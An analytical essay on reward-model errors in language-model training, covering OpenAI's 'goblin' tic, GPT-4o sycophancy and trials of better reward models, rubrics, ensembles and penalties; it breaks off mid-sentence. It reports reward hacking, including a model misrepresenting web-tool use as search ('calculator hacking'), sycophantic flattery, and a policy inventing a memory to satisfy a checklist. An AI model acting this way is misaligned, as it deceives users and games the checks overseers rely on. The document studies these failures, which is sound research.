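OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training for this personality. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

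Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word at about

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times the rate of the other personalities combined. The Nerdy system prompt could explain some of this, since it asked for playfulness, but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next.

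The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the scores of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured responses with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

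The 76.2 per cent figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it does not measure how large the advantage was. The comparison also did not control for other differences between the responses. Those that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in each response and scoring it again. The policy would have learned the word in either case, though, because training makes a high-scoring response more likely as a whole, including words that did not raise its score.

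### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy system prompt. In theory, this reward should not have changed responses to other prompts, because the formula for the optimal policy treats every prompt separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

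To test for this, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both, but the absolute rates could still have been very different. For example, if one in 100 Nerdy samples and one in 10,000 other samples had initially mentioned a creature, a tenfold rise would bring the rates to one in 10 and one in 1,000.

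*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a web article about the incident, reports figures that complicate this explanation. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" reportedly rose by 3,881.4 per cent under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2 per cent under the default one. A small reward error could produce the fortyfold rise, since at a $\beta$ of 0.1 a lead of about 0.37 points would be enough. But if the default figure is right, the spread that OpenAI saw during training had not yet reached ordinary conversations with GPT-5.4. Another part of training may have suppressed the word there, or OpenAI may have tracked a different training run.

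The habit could also spread through supervised training, because OpenAI reused some of the policy's responses as examples. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

Reusing responses in this way extends the feedback loop of on-policy training from one model to the next. A model trained only on such data would learn the habit without being trained on the reward signal that encouraged it. The same could happen with preference data for offline DPO.

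GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The supervised data are a likely cause, but OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the source of the problem, so some reward for creature words may also have remained. OpenAI's report does not separate the two effects.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The drop confirms that the personality was producing many of the mentions, but not that the reward had caused them, because retiring the personality also removed the playful system prompt. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words, but it published no measurements for a model trained after both changes. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress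 the habit.

### Checks from outside OpenAI

Outsiders could confirm the habit more easily than its cause. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported that GPT models' use of creature words had also changed on its own site, where the models had no instruction to avoid them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post that quotes this finding, describes an hour of tests run before OpenAI explained the cause. When the blogger asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in five of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also did not mention goblins in ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure. The blogger took these results as evidence that training was not the cause, but OpenAI's report soon contradicted this.

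The blogger's tests were reasonable but too small, and one-word answers are too short to contain a metaphor. Even if one open-ended reply in 100 mentioned a goblin, a sample of ten replies would include no goblins about 90 per cent of the time. The habit might also have depended on topics or instructions that the blogger did not try.

Outside analyses of the GPT-4o incident have a different weakness, which is that they depend on information from OpenAI or its employees. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes AI failures in the form of medical case reports, attributes the incident to a feedback signal that gave too much weight to immediate satisfaction. But it relies on OpenAI's public communications for the case, so its agreement with the company is not independent evidence. The New York Times interviews add more because some employees spoke without the company's approval, but the interviews also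 report conclusions reached inside OpenAI.

### One error of meaning and one of style

In the GPT-4o incident, the training signals rewarded agreement as if it were help. This is mainly a semantic error, because whether "that's a good idea" is helpful depends on the idea. The goblin reward favored a particular word as if it were playfulness, which is a stylistic error. The stylistic error was easier to look for, because Codex could search for "goblin", whereas a search for agreement would also return every case in which the user was right.

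The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart at first. OpenAI says some testers of the GPT-4o update were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. They may have been responding to the same change that later led the model to validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. If so, dismissing the unusual tone as a matter of taste would have meant missing an early sign of worse advice.

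In both cases, people noticed something that the main metrics had not shown. But the A/B tests also recorded human reactions, and those were favourable. The difference seems to be whether people were judging individual replies or many of them. A user comparing two replies may enjoy the warmer one, while an expert who spends hours with the model, or a customer who has received the tenth compliment of the day, can recognise a pattern. OpenAI similarly remarks that a single goblin could be harmless or even charming.

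Better scoring of individual responses might therefore not have prevented the goblin problem. A reward model scoring one reply has no information about the thousands of others that use the same playful metaphor, so its score could match a reader's judgment of that reply and still miss the repetition. Catching it would require measuring across many responses, for example by comparing word frequencies between the old and new models. For sycophancy, the corresponding evidence might be how someone feels about the advice weeks later.

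### Other faults in deployed models

Reward errors also occur where taste is not involved. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In a passage reposted by Jayjader, a forum user, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. It accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deception after release. A program could in principle have checked whether a search had taken place, so the difficulty of judging style did not cause the error.

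OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that would have caught this problem. The test takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 7 of 13 for a test based on deliberately difficult prompts. Its frequency forecasts could still be far off. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the conditions in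 which they generated the test replies and those in the released product.

The main study tracked 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tools. Counting creature words in the same replies would be simple if someone thought to look for them. Detecting sycophancy would require a grader that could distinguish justified agreement from flattery, which the reward signals had failed to do.

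A chatbot's answers can get worse for reasons other than its reward signals. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool described various problems, which the company traced to three product changes. The model's weights had not changed. In one of these changes, Anthropic edited the system prompt to make a wordy new model more concise. Users who saw only the answers could easily have blamed training.

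Other Anthropic cases show that a developer's own explanation can be uncertain. Anthropic revised its first account of several cybersecurity incidents after a longer investigation and found no single cause in training. It agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff. Training errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed some of three models' private reasoning to the reward function.

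### What an ablation would add

The OpenAI reports are good evidence that reward errors in commercial training can pass the developer's usual checks and reach the public. They are weaker evidence about how much each cause contributed, because several things changed at once, and OpenAI chose which records to examine and publish and has not published an ablation (an experiment that repeats the training with one component removed). Two detailed reports also cannot show how often such errors occur, since developers need not disclose the errors they find and may miss others.

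*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what an ablation can establish in a small experiment. The researchers gave two language model judges different preferences, such as one for elephants and one for tigers, and tested whether a policy trained on one judge's scores would acquire that judge's preference. To find the part of the reward responsible, they had both judges score every response. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the training judge's reward can be split into a shared part and a part specific to that judge:

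$$c=\frac{r_1+r_2}{2},\qquad s=\frac{r_1-r_2}{2},\qquad r=c+\alpha s.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the policy trains on the first judge's ordinary score, and with $\alpha=0$, it trains only on the part of that score the judges share. In both settings where the researchers tried this, removing the judge-specific part stopped the preference from passing to the policy, although that part made up only a few per cent of the variance in reward. The policy still learned the required format from the shared part. In two settings, the preference still passed to the policy when the researchers kept only the order of the scores and not the distances between them.

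For the goblins, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model on the same supervised data, one with the original Nerdy reward and one with a version that ignores creature words. Repeating both runs with filtered data would show how much the reused examples added. For GPT-4o, it could remove the thumbs signal but keep the other April changes, then keep the signal but remove the other changes. If flattery appeared only when the signal and the other changes were combined, that would support the company's suggestion that changes that looked harmless separately caused the problem together.

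## Trials of better reward models

The most direct way to test whether a better reward model produces better writing is to train the same policy twice, changing only the reward model, and have people compare the results. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on stories in *Rewarding Creativity*. Most other trials of improved reward models either show only that the reward model predicts labels better or use another language model to grade the policy.

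### Teaching a reward model to give reasons

In this trial, the policy continues a story using character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what comes next. A generative reward model reads two continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional effect, and then picks the better one.

To learn this, a model needs examples of analyses, but labelers usually supply only verdicts. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories for Li and colleagues without explaining their choices. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, swapping the order of the stories the second time. They kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. That left about 1,400 analyses, which they trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate.

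They then continued training with GRPO. The model wrote several analyses of the same pair, and each earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. This makes judging a checkable task, even though the label records someone's taste. Some of the pairs were the screenwriters' pairs that Gemini had misjudged or judged inconsistently, and the rest were new pairs on which several language models agreed in both presentation orders. An appendix describes the training labels as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much human judgement went into them.

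The reward depends only on the verdict, and a guess between two stories is right half the time, so a poor analysis can be rewarded by luck. The machine-labeled pairs include only cases where the models agreed, so training on them can't teach any taste that readers have and the models lack.

The team tested the reward models on 500 further pairs that screenwriters had labeled:

| Size of reward model | Sequence classifier | Generative, after imitation | Generative, after GRPO |
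|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0 per cent on the same pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0, so the best student did better than its teacher. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The student clearly beat the classifiers, but its lead over Claude is less certain. The team chose pairs that differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, and two stories from the same policy may be harder to tell apart.

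The large gap between generative reward models and classifiers may shrink with more data. On LitBench, which has far more comparisons, *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of about 78 per cent for the best classifiers and 80.7 per cent for its own generative model. A classifier that scores 54 per cent on stories has probably been trained on too few suitable examples, so its score is weak evidence of what classifiers can learn.

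### From better verdicts to better stories

A model that compares two stories does not produce the single score that GRPO needs. Li and colleagues solved this by picking one of the policy's stories at random from each group as a reference. Every other story in the group earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it did not. If $p(y)$ is a story's average chance of beating the others, its expected reward is

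$$2\,p(y)-1,$$

which ranks stories by Borda count among the policy's own outputs. The size of a difference disappears. A story that the reward model always finds slightly better than its rivals earns as much as one that it always finds far better.

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much the better reward model helps. If a reward model picks the better of two stories 68.3 per cent of the time, the better story earns 0.683 − 0.317 = 0.366 on average. At 54.1 per cent it earns 0.082, so the signal towards quality is about four and a half times weaker. This assumes that the model's errors are random, not the result of a shared bias such as favouring hopeful endings.

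The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on fiction. Annotators compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervised starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard GRPO with the classifier | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second row reflects two changes, because the full system also weights its rewards differently. When Li and colleagues kept that weighting and replaced only the reward model, annotators preferred stories from the model trained with the generative reward model 62.7 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that a better reward model can lead to writing that people prefer, although the paper does not describe the annotators.

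The table also suggests that on-policy training achieved little with the weak reward model. Leaving out ties, the final policy's odds of beating the starting model correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of $\ln(72.4/17.5)\approx 1.42$, and its odds of beating standard GRPO to a gap of 1.16. If one score per policy describes these preferences, standard GRPO with the classifier is only 0.26 above the starting model and would beat it about 56 per cent of the time. On this estimate, less than a fifth of the improvement came before the team changed the reward model and the weighting.

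Li and colleagues attribute their result to the reward model's explicit reasoning. But their test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of accuracy, because the classifier they used for comparison gave no reasoning and its judgments were nearly random. A generative model that gives only a verdict would be a fairer comparison. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, such models usually trained better policies than models that reasoned first.

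The weighting can make training favour less predictable text even when there is no mistake to correct, a side effect the paper does not discuss. A correct verdict earns 1.5 if the model was uncertain of its text and 0.5 if it was confident, and GRPO then subtracts the group average. If every verdict in a group is correct and half are confident, the confident ones end up at −0.5 and the uncertain ones at +0.5. This may be why the unpredictability of the largest reward model's output rose steadily during training, which the paper presents as a benefit. Still, in 58.9 per cent of comparisons, annotators preferred stories produced with this weighting to those produced with uniform weights.

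Comparing stories only within a group cannot correct a fault that all of them share, however accurate the reward model is. If every story opens with the same line, the line gives none of them an advantage, so the reward does not discourage it. A habit can therefore spread while it helps stories win comparisons, then persist once every story has it.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric divides one hard judgement into several easier ones. A person or a language model writes criteria for a request, a grader gives the response a mark $g_k$ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the reward is typically a weighted average:

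$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A checklist scores each criterion 0 or 1. People can agree more easily on whether a condolence letter names the person who died than on whether it is tactful, and a developer can see which criteria a response failed.

The standard objection is that a policy can satisfy every item on a checklist without doing what the checklist was meant to reward. Suppose a checklist for condolence letters has four items of equal weight: name the person who died, share a memory of them, offer help and avoid stock phrases. Someone who hardly knew the dead man has no memory to share, so an honest letter scores 0.75, while a letter with an invented memory scores 1. If both letters are equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy invents the memory 92 per cent of the time, even though the grader marks every item correctly. A fifth item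 asking for honesty would help only if the grader could tell that the memory was false.

Written criteria tend to cover what is easy to put into words. To label stories automatically, Li and colleagues prompted a language model to write a few criteria for each task, and included four general ones in the prompt, on plot, character, logic and pacing. None of the four mentions originality or the quality of the prose.

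In *UniCreative*, Wei and colleagues use a critic model to write five criteria for each request. A separate reward model then reads the criteria and picks the better of two responses, without adding up scores. For a wedding blessing, the critic listed emotional resonance, originality, concision, cultural fit and beauty of language. This method lets the reward model weigh the criteria differently for each pair, but its choice doesn't show whether it used them at all.

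The team trained the reward model on 43,000 story comparisons from LitBench and 6,000 comparisons of Chinese greetings, swapping the order of the responses half the time to reduce position bias. Training raised its score on LitBench from 68.8 to 80.7 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the score as agreement with experts, but its evaluation section describes it as agreement with commercial language models. The untrained model had neither the criteria nor the 49,000 comparisons, so the trial does not show how much the criteria contributed to the gain. They may have contributed little, since rubrics hardly changed how well judges agreed with people on creative writing in Chen and colleagues' test.

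On-policy training then raised the scores of all three Qwen3 policies on WritingBench, a test with 1,000 writing tasks:

| Policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 63.1 | 73.7 |
| 4 billion | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| 8 billion | 77.1 | 82.4 |

In literature and art, the largest policy's WritingBench score rose from 73.7 to 80.8. But much like the training reward, WritingBench uses one language model to write criteria for each task and another to score the response against them. If both systems overrate the same features, such as polished phrases or visible structure, a policy that learns to produce them will score higher without pleasing readers more. The trained 8-billion-parameter policy scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.5), but confirming that ranking would require human readers.

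The same problem is more severe for the short greetings. The share rated "excellent" rose from 68.0 to 93.6 per cent for the largest policy, whose reward model was trained on comparisons from the same greetings dataset.

*UniCreative* also shows how a checkable rule can outweigh the judgement of quality. Winning a comparison adds 2 points and losing one subtracts 2. The policy may write a hidden plan before its answer, and the developers wanted plans for long texts but not for short ones, so using the wrong mode subtracts 5 points. A poem that wins its comparison but began with a plan therefore scores −3, while a poem that loses without a plan scores −2. The worse poem scores higher, even though the system removes the plan before the comparison and neither the reward model nor a reader would see it.

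One of the developers' examples shows the reason for the rule. A model that planned first received a request for "a single, punchy marketing slogan" about Zen Buddhism. It planned six points, wrote a slogan and then continued for several paragraphs, with survey statistics. Forced planning caused this response, not a rubric reward, but it shows how text can cover its list of points and still fail the request. These trials don't show how often rubric rewards lead to such results, since finding out would require people to read responses with high rubric scores.

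### Fresh labels from the current policy

Generative models and rubrics change how a reward model judges. Another remedy changes what it learns from, by retraining it on responses like those the policy now writes. To see what this can fix, let $r_{\text{label}}$ be the reward that would best predict the labelers' choices. The reward model's error then has two parts:

$$r-r^*=\underbrace{(r-r_{\text{label}})}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{label}}-r^*)}_{\text{label error}}.$$

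New comparisons reduce the reward model's error in predicting labels for the policy's current outputs, but they don't reduce errors in the labels themselves, as the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment showed.

Collecting new human labels in every round is expensive, so Lang and colleagues tried to do without them. They first trained a reward model and a policy based on LLaMA-7B in the usual way. They then retrained the reward model using the policy's outputs and used it to train a new policy, starting again from the supervised model.

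In their more successful version, the policy generated ten answers to each instruction, and a small language model grouped them by meaning. If at least half of the answers meant the same thing, the team used one of those as the preferred response and one of the others as the rejected response. This assumes that a model's most consistent answer is usually its best.

Relying on the most common answer is reasonable for a question like why the sky is blue, but for a poem that answer is likely to be the most predictable one. Lang and colleagues found that subjective and creative instructions tended to fall below the threshold, so they produced no new training pairs. In practice, the method therefore rarely goes wrong in this way, but the refreshed reward model had mostly old labels to rely on where people's preferences concern style.

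The other version uses no new labels. It treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. For a factual question, this can filter out irrelevant wording. But two good poems on the same subject may share little else, and a reward model has to score the differences between them.

| Training | Win rate judged by people | Win rate judged by language models |
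|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on shared content | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on majority answers | 57.4% | 50.2% |

The win rates are against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. With human raters, the refreshed policy's win rate was 2.3 points higher than ordinary PPO's, a difference that chance could produce with samples of this size. The PPO figure also comes from the earlier AlpacaFarm study, so the raters may have differed. The gain in the last column is a little larger, but there simulated annotators built from language models both labeled the original training data and judged the final policies, so the judge was much like the source of the training labels.

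The new labels were not very accurate either. The simulated annotators agreed with 59 per cent of the majority-based pairs, compared with 56 per cent when the old reward model ranked two answers. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so a method meant to correct a reward model on longer outputs may have increased its bias towards length.

A cheaper option is to reuse old human labels selectively. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training after each round and trained the reward model on the 2,000 existing comparisons whose responses were closest in style to the policy's current ones. After two rounds, their small GPT-2 policies won 53 to 59 per cent of head-to-head tests against a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random comparisons. Two of the four versions won 55 per cent against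 a policy whose reward model had learned from 75,000 comparisons, and the other two won 41 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than human raters, judged all of these tests. This method can emphasise relevant labels but cannot supply labels for a style that nobody has compared yet.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Sampling from the policy can easily miss rare bad responses with very high scores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a method called REFORM to search for them.

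To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, $\pi^-$, which tends to write what people rejected. At each step they take the most likely next tokens and choose the one that maximises

$$r_\phi(x,\,y_{<i}\,t)+\alpha\log\pi^-(t\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $t$ the candidate token. The reward term steers the text towards a high score, and the other term, with strength $\alpha$, keeps it fluent and typical of the bad policy. A similar search with an ordinary policy looks for good responses that score too low. The reward model normally scores finished responses, so using it on partial ones is an approximation.

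They ran the search on the five per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, kept the generated responses that it misranked, and added them to the data with the correct ranking. For HH-RLHF, this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

The test used four changes that should not affect which response is better: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelled harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On ordinary pairs, their accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, too few to distinguish either drop from zero.

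Policies trained on the repaired reward model were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, whether the training used best-of-n, PPO or DPO. Gemini scored harmfulness, and nobody asked readers whether they preferred the new responses, so only a model's scores support the gain in robustness.

REFORM reduces prediction error in places that ordinary sampling rarely reaches, but it has to order each new pair correctly without human labels. This is often possible for safety, since a recipe for poison is still harmful when it is misspelled. But when an ordinarily good policy is pushed to write a story that scores badly, the result could be dull, strange or excellent, so we can't assume that the story is good and the reward model misjudged it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the examples, which would make the method much more suitable for style. They do not claim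 that the repaired model is robust to paraphrases in different styles.

### Fitting a reward model to one reader

All these methods still give each response one score for everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replace it with a score for each user. For user $h$, the reward is

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

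The features $\phi_i$ are the same for everyone, and the weights $w_{h,i}$ describe how much this user likes or dislikes each one. The model learns the features from many people's comparisons, using an anonymous identifier to track who made each choice. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, by ordinary logistic regression. Nobody has to name the features. One might turn out to track ornate prose, and readers who like ornate prose would get a positive weight on it.

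The team also analysed how to collect the data. Suppose $m$ people each label $n$ pairs. With high probability, the gap between a given reward model's training loss and its loss on new users is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss for a single user and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across users. More labels per person reduce only the former. If the variances are 0.09 and 0.01, then 10,000 labels from 100 people give a value about three times as high as 10,000 labels from 10,000 people. For a fixed budget, the bound favours asking as many people as possible, though fitting one person's weights still takes several of that person's choices.

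Barreto and colleagues tested the method with synthetic users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. With ten comparisons from a new user, the adapted model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. With 30 comparisons, the adapted reward model also chose users' preferred responses more often than an unadapted one did, and the gap widened as the number of candidate responses increased to 40.

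The synthetic users suit the method well because their tastes are weighted sums of features and they never contradict themselves. Their 13 likes or dislikes also amount to only 13 bits of information, which 30 comparisons could in principle supply. The method may need many more comparisons for a person whose taste for irony depends on the subject and the day.

A test closer to real preferences simulated users with other reward models. After 50 comparisons, the adapted model matched or beat the unadapted one in most cases. The simulated users reflect averages over many people, so they probably disagree less than individuals would. The experiments selected among existing responses and did not train a policy, and no human judged the selections.

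Personal rewards would help the 40 per cent of readers who want ornate prose but always get plain prose. However, they could also increase flattery for the people who reward it. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of −0.2 for four fifths of users and +0.3 for the rest. A single reward model that learns the average gives it −0.1, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the optimal policy flatters everyone 27 per cent of the time. With personal rewards, it flatters the majority 12 per cent of the time and the others 95 per cent. The overall rate rises only slightly, to 29 per cent, but most of the flattery now goes to the users most inclined to believe it.

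Barreto and colleagues did not test for this, but their design offers a partial remedy. They point out that developers can add their own features for qualities such as safety and factuality. A developer could fix the weights on those features for everyone and let users change only the weights for style. This works as far as style can be separated from those qualities. A developer cannot tell from thirty choices whether a user likes a warm tone or likes hearing that they are right, unless some of the comparisons put the two in conflict.

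### Is better reward modelling enough?

*Rewarding Creativity* replaced a very weak reward model with a fairly good one and found a large improvement. This supports the claim that better reward modelling improves on-policy training, even for fiction, which depends heavily on taste. It doesn't show that the same method would make a fairly good reward model reliable. Annotators compared only the finished policies, so it also doesn't show that the policy would keep improving with longer training.

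A reward model can predict labels better by relying on features other than quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the area under the curve rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This improvement is useful for ranking existing replies, but it could make on-policy training worse, because a policy can change its length or repeat words from the prompt far more easily than it can become more helpful. The trial trained no policy, so it does not show whether the better predictions would outweigh this risk.

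Better reward modelling is therefore the right way to reduce prediction error, and the trials give some evidence that it works. Reducing label error requires better judgements, and a reward model that predicts the labels more accurately cannot provide them or determine whose judgement should set the standard.

In a stronger trial, people who supplied none of the training labels would compare the two policies at several points during training. Each point would require nearly 800 comparisons to reliably detect a true preference of 55 to 45. Five points would require about 3,900, almost as many as the screenwriters made to train the reward model.

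## Trials of removing biases and limiting optimisation

Developers can also leave a reward model's errors in place and try to limit the damage. Some methods restrict how far training optimises the policy for the reward model's score. Others correct the score for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Raising $\beta$ weakens the effects of a reward model's errors and its correct judgements equally. This helps when the real differences in quality are much larger than the errors. Suppose a reward model rightly scores correct answers two points higher than incorrect ones, but wrongly adds 0.2 points for opening praise. The starting model answers correctly half the time and opens with praise half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy is almost always correct but praises 88 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it is still correct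 98 per cent of the time and praises only 60 per cent of the time.

The same trade fails when the real difference in quality is as small as the reward model's error. If a fresh image makes a poem 0.2 points better and the reward model overrates a cliché by 0.2 points, training raises the odds of both by the same factor at every $\beta$, so a penalty strong enough to keep out the cliché will keep out the image too.

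Gao and colleagues likened the KL penalty to early stopping, which works only if someone notices that the true reward has started to fall. Such a fall is easy to notice in mathematics. Yang, Yang and colleagues (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026) trained policies with PPO against several reward models. One of these models, InfoRM, compresses its representation of a response to filter out information that does not help predict preferences. After training, the InfoRM policy answered 48.0 per cent of familiar kinds of problem correctly, down from 66.9 per cent before, and the gap between its accuracy and the predicted reward kept growing. Anyone checking the answers during training could have stopped in time. To notice a similar fall in the quality of poems, a developer would need a new round of human comparisons at every checkpoint.

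### Bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits how much any response can earn. It compares the response's score with that of a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $r'$ is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference, so it cannot exceed 1. A response that scores 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.953, and one that scores 3.2 points above it gets 0.961. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by only about 1.09, whereas the unshaped difference of 0.2 would multiply them by 7.4. A policy that already beats the reference comfortably therefore gains little by raising the score further. Fu and colleagues report a win rate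 on AlpacaEval 2.0 at least five percentage points higher than those of competing methods.

Reward shaping flattens real differences between very good responses along with the errors. GRPO would also undo much of this flattening, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the tiny remaining gaps large again.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average, or more cautiously the lowest score. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

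$$v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

If the reward models' errors are independent, averaging five models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring it below half. Shared errors also limit the benefit of taking the lowest score, which helps only where at least one model doesn't make the error.

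Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not end it, because the members share some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Reward models are likely to share errors about style. All five that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to text resembling one Qwen model's output, so such text would also get a higher average score.

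*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The reward models all start from the same pretrained model. Averaging them produces a single reward model, so scoring takes no more compute than usual. A policy trained on the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on one ordinary reward model. However, it is not obvious how averaging parameters could remove a mistake that every reward model learned from the same training comparisons.

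### Pessimism and noisy labels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, object that ensembles need a lot of computation and lack guarantees on new data. They combine three corrections in one training objective. A pessimism term lowers the reward of responses that a baseline policy rarely writes. In the offline DPO version, this amounts to rewarding the policy for keeping the baseline's responses likely. A length penalty deducts a fixed amount per token. Each comparison also gets its own adjustable noise term, so training can discount labels that look corrupted. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the error rates on corrupted data match the best known rates for clean data.

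The noise correction carries a risk for questions of taste, because an honest minority preference can look like a corrupted label. Normally, a comparison pulls on the score gap with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The noise term caps this pull at a constant $\lambda$. Take the readers who prefer plain to ornate prose by 60 to 40, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Leaving aside the other two corrections, the fitted gap $g$ balances the two groups when

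$$0.6\,\sigma(-g)=0.4\times 0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\ln 2.$$

The reward model now scores plain prose as if 67 per cent of readers preferred it. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this raises the odds that the optimal policy writes plainly from about 58:1 to 1,024:1.

### Taking length out of the score

A length penalty subtracts $\omega$ points per token from the score, so the optimal policy becomes

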